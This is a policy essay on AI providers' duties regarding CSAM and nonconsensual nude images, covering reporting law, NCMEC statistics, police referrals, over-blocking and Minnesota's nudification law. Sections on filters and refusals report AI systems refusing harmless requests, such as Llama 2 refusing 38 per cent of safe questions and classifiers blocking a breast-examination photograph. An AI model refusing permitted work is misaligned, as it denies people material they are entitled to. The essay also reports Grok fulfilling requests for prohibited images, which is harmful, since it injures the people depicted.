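Large services have too many conversations for people to read, so software selects the few that people review. OpenAI says its experts review possible child abuse cases only after a classifier has flagged them. If they find CSAM or a request for it, the company reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and bans the account. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI notifies that company, which can ban the user. OpenAI bans companies that fail to fix a persistent problem. Newsroom America reported in November that OpenAI had also joined Lantern, a programme in which companies share signals about child exploitation across platforms.

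Human review matters for accuracy, and it can also affect whether police need a warrant to open a reported file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google had matched by hash and reported without any employee looking at them. A provider that reports automatically may therefore slow an investigation.

Somebody still has to look at the material. OpenAI's guidance recommends training and well-being programmes for reviewers, and tools that limit what they see. Hash matching also reduces how much they have to view. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, and its systems now identify copies automatically. But a person may still have to view each newly generated picture.

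Review teams can also be too small. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

### The US duty to report

US law requires a provider to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge of" it, according to the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The law doesn't require providers to search for CSAM, partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If the government forced companies to search, defendants could try to have the evidence excluded.

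Once a provider completes a report, it must preserve the reported material for one year. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this period from 90 days, raised the penalties, and added child sex trafficking and online enticement to what providers must report. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises US statutes, a provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller. For repeat offences, the maximum fines are $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

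The duty covers a model-generated abuse image if it looks real or shows an identifiable child. It is less clear when a provider must report a refused request, because no image exists. Under the statute, a provider "may" report signs that an offence is planned or imminent. OpenAI avoids the difficulty by reporting both requests and images.

None of this helps the colleague, because the duty covers only child exploitation. A provider that finds a thousand fake nudes of adult women in its logs has no federal duty to tell the authorities or the women.

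### What the AI statistics count

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. NCMEC's breakdown shows that the 2025 figure is a very poor measure of how much CSAM people made with AI.

| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' finds in training data | Over 12,000 |
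| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to generate it | Over 30,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using AI on a CSAM file, with no text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |

Amazon scanned billions of public files before training its models. Its software used a deliberately broad threshold for matching them to known abuse images, and Amazon reported every match. When Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6 per cent as wrong. When first sent, the reports didn't include the file or its source, so police could do nothing with them.

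The CyberTipline form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for a generated picture, a text prompt, an uploaded photograph or an old image in a dataset. The resulting totals misled the public for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces how newspapers and a Senate press release took the 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in generated images. At least 78 per cent of those reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's involved generated material. NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was modernising the form, but that reports could only be as good as the information companies chose to supply.

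NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI CSAM. This is a better figure, but four in five of these reports are categorised as users applying AI to an existing abuse file without typing a prompt. OpenAI has seen users upload such files and ask for detailed descriptions, which is a serious crime but produces no new image. Only about 4 per cent of the 182,000 are categorised as users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM.

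Other errors make the problem look smaller. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000. The statistics also omit content that people make with open-weight models on their own computers, unless it later appears on a service that reports it.

Company totals need similar care. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day and 69 per cent more than the 75,027 of a year earlier. OpenAI says the total includes follow-up reports and that it may report the same user or file several times. The rise could also reflect more users or better detection. A company may report nothing because its service is very safe or because it isn't looking for prohibited content.

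Many reports also contain too little detail to use. NCMEC names 12 companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked enough information to work out where the offence happened. They include xAI, Character.AI's parent company, Amazon's AI division and the image company Invoke. Amazon and Invoke had signed Thorn's safety pledge. By early 2026, xAI's and Amazon's reports had improved significantly.

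### Chinese logs and European messages

China requires more record-keeping and much broader reporting. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network activity and security events for at least six months, but doesn't clearly require them to keep the full text of every chat. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If a user is using the service to break the law, the provider must also act against the account and keep the records. Because these duties cover all illegal content, a fake nude of an adult could lead to a report.

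The same rules limit logging by forbidding providers to collect unnecessary personal data or unlawfully retain identifiable prompts. Stored chats can still expose a great deal. Police examiners read more than 12,000 of them from Alien Chat, for example.

European law makes communications confidential by default. In 2021 the EU created a temporary exception that let email and messaging services scan voluntarily for CSAM, and in 2024 lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026. Without a further extension, services that scan private messages have lacked that protection since then. The exception was in any case written for messages between people. A prompt goes to the provider's own system, so a provider that screens prompts has to justify this mainly under general data protection law. It needs a lawful basis, must tell users, and may keep the data only as long as its purpose requires.

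### Private chats on somebody else's computer

People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. UnHerd (2026) describes these users as "thinking out loud inside someone else's platform". According to Dazed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has complained that these conversations lack the legal privilege that covers talks with a doctor or lawyer.

People other than safety reviewers may also read users' conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that under a ruling by the EU's top court, the company that collects the data must tell users. Providers weaken the case for safety logs when they use the same conversations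 for product development, because a user who accepts that an expert may check a suspected abuse image hasn't agreed to let a contractor read about his divorce.

Governments also ask providers for the data they log. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. It disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620.

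A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright suits. The general duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The order didn't cover business customers with zero-retention accounts, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI discards once it has answered.

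Accounts whose requests the provider doesn't store make sense for a hospital, but they would suit the operator of a nudifier app just as well. The provider can still run a classifier on each request before discarding it. However, it can't notice a pattern over several days, such as a user who returns with small edits to the same photograph, or investigate when a victim complains. Keeping only flagged files would preserve the most important evidence without storing a hospital's ordinary work.

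### When should a provider tell the police?

The main dispute of 2026 about reporting users began after a shooter killed eight people, five of them students, at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia on 10 February. OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the shooter's name.

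O'Leary added that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and promised a public report on violence prevention for early 2027.

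On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts it as the 38th case in that court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders declined. It relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens somebody. No court has extended that duty to an AI company, and OpenAI has not yet responded to the merits of the claim. In a separate dispute, OpenAI is asking a Canadian court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

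The therapist comparison is only partly convincing. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, whereas a reviewer reads a transcript that may be fiction. Therapists also don't screen hundreds of millions of people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack, and its review process identifies 45 of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users. Police would receive about 5,045 names, and fewer than 1 in 100 would belong to someone planning an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low threshold for reporting could send officers to many innocent people's homes.

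In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues for openness about companies' practices instead of a duty to report. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objects that proposals to restrict children's access to chatbots leave out what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a law could, without dictating every decision, require each company to publish its threshold for police referrals and the number it makes. At present, companies can keep even their thresholds secret. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) found no published standard for either of two police referrals that Anthropic made within six weeks.

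A request for CSAM can itself be a crime, and so now can a British user's request for a nude image of his colleague. Reviewers of these requests therefore don't have to predict what the user will do next. But providers have no general duty to refer such cases, and mass referral would overwhelm the police. Keeping the record for a fixed period, so that the colleague and the police can ask for it, would intrude on fewer people than referring every case.

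### Does looking make a provider liable?

A provider that reviews its logs gains knowledge that can be used against it. It has to report only the CSAM it knows about. British Columbia can allege that OpenAI ignored a warning only because the company had a system that produced one. The province also pleads that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and then did so carelessly, a claim that a company without such a system would not face.

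US law gives providers limited protection. Counsel Stack reproduces a provision that bars civil claims and criminal charges arising from a provider's reporting and preservation of CSAM, unless the provider acted with intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. This protects a company that reports an innocent customer by mistake. It probably doesn't protect a company against a victim's claim if its model made the reported image, because that claim would arise from making the image.

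US courts can also treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that switched off its classifier after reading alarming test results might meet that standard, but the standard is harder to apply to a provider that never installed one.

A provider shouldn't gain from choosing not to check its output. The rule that rewards this choice suits hosts, but an image generator can check each picture before delivery. Courts and regulators could therefore ask what a reasonable provider would have detected, and treat a missing check as a failure of care. They should also avoid the problem in *Bouck*, where the judge let Meta's automated review count as evidence that the company knew of the fraud.

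A provider can check for prohibited content without keeping a permanent log, so privacy is a poor excuse for not checking. It can examine a user's request and the finished picture in memory, keep the few files it flags, and delete the rest. It can also count the prohibited requests it refused and the failures reviewers later found, without storing anyone's name. The provider, and anyone who sued it, could still tell from those counts if its safeguards were failing.

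## What do strict duties cost, and whom do they fail to reach?

A provider can avoid nearly all failures by refusing every request that involves a human body. This would stop a man from generating a fake nude of his colleague, but it would also stop a nurse from illustrating a leaflet on breast examination. Critics say strict duties push providers towards this kind of caution, yet fail to reach the nudifier sites and open-weight models that a determined user can turn to instead.

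### Why a provider may block too much

Suppose a user pays 2 cents for an edit that is worth 50 cents to him, and a prohibited picture causes $5,000 of harm. A provider that must pay for that harm loses money, on average, on any edit with more than a one in 250,000 chance of producing a prohibited picture. If it also counted the user's benefit, it would refuse only edits with a risk above about one in 10,000. The provider pays for all of the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it refuses many edits that are worth allowing.

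A penalty of $500,000 per picture would lower the provider's limit to one in 25 million. No classifier can reach that level of certainty about a photograph of a person, so the cheapest response might be to stop editing such photographs. These numbers are invented, but companies do react this way. Craigslist closed its entire personals section in 2018, after Congress made websites liable for facilitating prostitution.

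Competition limits over-blocking, since customers leave a service that refuses too much, but the effect is weak when every competitor faces the same penalty. A negligence rule limits over-blocking more, because a provider that has taken reasonable precautions isn't liable for the pictures that still get through.

Providers can also allow too much when someone else bears the harm, as Grok did in January when it fulfilled plain requests for prohibited content. Lawsuits have since given its owner, SpaceX, a reason to be careful. The company has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation over Grok and other matters, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

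### What filters refuse by mistake

Classifiers that look for nudity can block sexual health material because they can't easily recognise a medical purpose. For a 2023 Guardian investigation, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested several companies' classifiers on a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a breast examination. Microsoft's classifier rated the picture as explicitly sexual with 82 per cent confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. A provider that used either classifier to block images automatically would have refused a nurse who asked for such a picture.

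Filters on training data have removed harmless writing about gay people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used dataset whose makers had deleted every web page containing a word from a blocklist. In small samples of the deleted pages, 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" and 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. A model trained on the remaining pages has seen less ordinary writing about these groups, and changing which requests it refuses cannot restore what was removed.

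For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues asked 20 professional comedians to write with chatbots. Some said that the safeguards blocked material about minorities, including material that members of those minorities wanted to write about themselves. Users' complaints about Character.AI's filters suggest a similar problem with fiction.

All these systems are old by the standards of December 2026, and newer models may do better. In the more recent test of image editors described earlier, Gemini and GPT each refused more than 10% of harmless edits. But that test didn't focus on health, art or gay subjects, and the large providers rarely publish figures on wrong refusals by topic. So nobody outside the companies can say how much lawful expression a stricter duty would prevent.

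How often a model refuses safe requests depends partly on its settings. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 model 250 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones. The model fully refused 38 per cent with Meta's original system prompt and 14 per cent without it.

Adult modes could restore access to some lawful content, but OpenAI has found it difficult to introduce one. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the change, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Meanwhile, xAI offered a "spicy" mode, but its safeguards failed badly.

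A written love scene between invented adults depicts no real person, so the provider mainly has to keep it away from children. A sexual edit of a real person's photograph also requires that person's consent, which the provider usually can't verify. A provider could therefore permit erotic fiction but refuse all sexual edits of real people's photographs. A duty confined to such edits would restrict fiction very little, though it would inconvenience people who want revealing pictures of themselves.

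### Is a generated picture protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, so it does not stop a provider from choosing to refuse a request. It becomes relevant when a law forces the provider to refuse.

Courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech, or whose speech it would be. In the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge said in May 2025 that she wasn't yet prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech, but she let the company defend its users' right to receive it. A provider that claimed the output as its own speech would find it harder to argue under Section 230 that somebody else supplied the content.

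Material is obscene, and so has no constitutional protection, if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. An ordinary nude rarely meets that test, so a state that bans fake nudes of adults needs another justification, such as protecting the depicted person's privacy.

CSAM made with real children is also unprotected. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to pictures that only appear to show a minor. It reasoned that a ban on real CSAM is justified because making the material abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the injury, whereas a virtual picture records no crime. The government argued that virtual pictures encourage abusers, help them groom children and make real CSAM harder to prosecute, but the Court found these arguments insufficient.

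*Ashcroft* left obscenity law intact, so prosecutors can still act against obscene invented pictures. It also left in place a ban on altering pictures of real, identifiable children, which the challengers hadn't contested. The colleague is an adult, but she is also a real person harmed by the picture, so the main reason for protecting virtual pictures doesn't apply to nudification.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court now hearing xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law, ruled on an altered picture in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). A man had put a girl's face on an adult's body in a sexual picture. The court declined to treat the picture as automatically unprotected by the First Amendment, because nobody had abused a child to make it. But it upheld his conviction because the government's interest in protecting the girl was strong enough to satisfy the strictest constitutional test.

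### What Anderegg settled

*United States v. Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026) tested how *Ashcroft* applies to pictures made with a modern image model. The government alleged that Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion to make hyper-realistic pictures of young children in sexual acts. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such pictures, and with sending some to a minor under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

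On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. The court followed *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 ruling that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1990 for CSAM that depicts actual children. The new ruling concerns pictures that don't depict a particular child, as PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* explains, so it doesn't cover a nudified picture of a real schoolgirl.

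The ruling gives hosted providers almost no protection, because a company that generates a picture on its servers and sends it to a customer isn't possessing it at home. It may not protect the customer either. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge to a conviction for *receiving* obscene anime pictures of children, and held that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to review that case.

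A person who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't receive the picture from anyone, which makes him harder to prosecute. But he does produce it, and the judge let the production charge against Anderegg stand. The government's appeal didn't concern that charge, so the Seventh Circuit hasn't decided whether the Constitution permits it.

One of the appeals judges agreed that precedent required the result but wanted more guidance from the Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court needs to clarify the law. The rules on home possession date from decades when people had to get obscene pictures from someone else, which gave the police a sale or delivery to investigate.

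### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law goes further than prosecuting individual users by making the company behind a tool liable for what the tool can do. The legislature passed it in spring 2026 with one vote against. Three women had testified about a man they knew who used AI to make sexual pictures of them and dozens of others. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work.

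The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" pictures or nudifying pictures for them. Nudifying means altering or generating a picture of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original picture didn't show, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would believe it belongs to that person. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their losses, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

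A provider can break this law without knowing about the picture and despite good safeguards. The law has no exception for consent, art, medicine or news. Its list of intimate parts, which comes from the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the "breast of a human being".

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that so broad a definition covers shirtless men and people in swimwear. One of its examples is a generated picture of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The company also objects to being liable for pictures that its terms forbid and its safeguards try to prevent.

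Critics with no sympathy for xAI share some of these objections. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law could penalise a provider for helping people edit photographs of themselves. It adds that Minnesota's highest court had already shown how to write a narrower law. In 2020 that court upheld a ban on spreading real intimate pictures without consent, partly because the ban required intent and exempted several legitimate purposes. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, supported an early version of the nudification bill but says the final one doesn't balance free speech against victims' need for a remedy.

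The state replies that its law regulates a tool, not an idea, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a substantial public interest and a law that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means that would work. The state says its law would pass either test because the injury occurs when the tool makes the picture, so laws against sharing come too late to prevent it.

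The state's argument about harm is persuasive, but its answer on satire is weaker. The state says the realism requirement exempts parody because nobody would take a parody as fact. But the statute's test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person. A viewer might believe that about a lifelike image of a shirtless politician while knowing that the scene never happened. The state also suggests making such a picture in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if the law already exempted it.

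On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true of most people, but it doesn't help someone who wants to see the likely result of breast reconstruction. An exception for informed consent would meet this objection, but the provider would have to verify that the person consenting was the one in the photograph.

Minnesota says its law covers images in which a tool has put a clothed person into tight swimming trunks, so the law would reach many of the bikini pictures from January that the EU's ban and the TAKE IT DOWN Act miss. Narrowing the law's list of body parts would give up that coverage. Adding exceptions for consent and satire would keep it while removing much of the law's overreach.

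The penalty may already have affected lawful uses. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok Imagine's editing features, and that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. This fits the prediction that a heavy penalty makes a company withdraw more than the law requires, but it is weak evidence because xAI is challenging the law and has an interest in showing that it is burdensome.

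### The judge's response, and the law's present status

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request for an emergency order on 31 July and its request for a longer injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but called the constitutional issues "complex" and said that the state's pending motion to dismiss the case would bring them before him.

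On 9 September he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). The Eighth Circuit suspended it on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*).

The state can't enforce the law while the suspension order stands, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have issued a final ruling on the law's validity. The suspension doesn't show that the appeals judges consider the law unconstitutional. They may have disagreed with Frank about the delay, or thought that penalties of $500,000 per use justified a pause.

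### Users who move to other tools

If every large service refused to generate a nude image of the colleague, the man could still download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer. Nobody would check his prompt, keep a log or close his account. He would need a suitable graphics card, software and time to learn it, although guides and ready-made packages reduce the effort.

Model-sharing sites reduce it further by offering add-ons that teach an image model to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the models. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The downloads show that the open route isn't confined to experts, but not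 how many people used the models or how many sexual pictures they made.

Nudifier sites are easier still. RAINN told Minnesota's legislators that nudify apps had 24 million users in a single month, and that 16 websites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Indicator's 2025 audit of 85 such sites estimated that together they had 18.5 million visitors a month and made up to $36 million a year. None of these figures measures the number of pictures or victims.

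Minnesota's law covers nudifier sites directly, but it may miss some open-weight models. It exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial use of individual technical or artistic judgment. This exemption protects Photoshop, and the publisher of a hard-to-install model could argue that it protects the model too. However, installing software isn't the same as shaping a picture, and no court has decided whether the exemption applies.

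### Pressure on app stores, hosts and payment firms

A nudifier site's operator may be anonymous and abroad, but the business still needs customers, servers and a way to take payment. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of the 16 websites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten had closed or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. As in the Australian case, some of the services remained available elsewhere.

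App stores can act faster because they control which apps they list. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together the apps had more than 700 million downloads, though many of the apps also had innocent uses. Apple removed 28 apps after receiving the findings, and Google suspended several. Both companies' rules already forbade this kind of sexual content, so they could have found the apps themselves.

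Pressure from payment processors led Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models and a signatory of Thorn's pledge, to ban models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. The ban removed the models from the place where most people looked for them, but it didn't destroy them.

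This kind of pressure also harms lawful expression. A payment firm has little to gain from a small site that sells erotic art and a lot to lose from a scandal, so it has even more reason than an AI provider to refuse too much. An artist who loses a payment account may also struggle to find out why. Duties on payment firms would be safer if they covered services that an authority had identified as nudifiers, rather than sexual content in general.

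### Does displacement defeat the duties?

Displacement would make a duty on large services fail only if nearly everyone those services refused made the picture elsewhere. Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is uncommon. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26 per cent of their observations, and benefits spreading beyond the protected area in 27 per cent. But displacement may be more common online, because moving to another website takes much less effort than moving to another neighbourhood.

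The evidence on sexual deepfakes is mixed. Some forums grew around the time MrDeepfakes closed, which suggests that committed users find replacements, but those users were already looking for such material. Many people who prompted Grok under a stranger's photograph on X in January may have been joining in with a crowd, and nobody appears to have tracked how many turned to a nudifier after Grok began to refuse.

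A duty can still be worthwhile when many users move to other services. In the earlier worked example, the first check on a photo service cost $3 million a year and avoided $9 million of harm. It would still be worth its cost unless more than two-thirds of that harm reappeared elsewhere. The stricter second check cost more than the harm it avoided even with no displacement, so any displacement strengthens the case against it.

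The pictures that people make elsewhere may also do less harm, or more. A man who generates a fake nude of a colleague on his own computer has still violated her, but he hasn't posted it under her photograph, where she would be notified of it, as Grok did. But nudifier sites produce more explicit pictures than most of those Grok posted on X, and a user who moves to one leaves no record with a provider that reports abuse.

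Making these images harder to produce probably matters most for children. Molly Kelly, one of the Minnesota witnesses, told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a fake pornographic picture of her "in the time it takes to walk between classes". A boy acting on impulse is less likely to go through with it if he has to find a site, pay for it and wait, and least likely if he has to install a model at home. Duties on hosted services do not reach a practised abuser who has already installed one. Stopping him depends on the police and on what developers removed from the model before releasing it.
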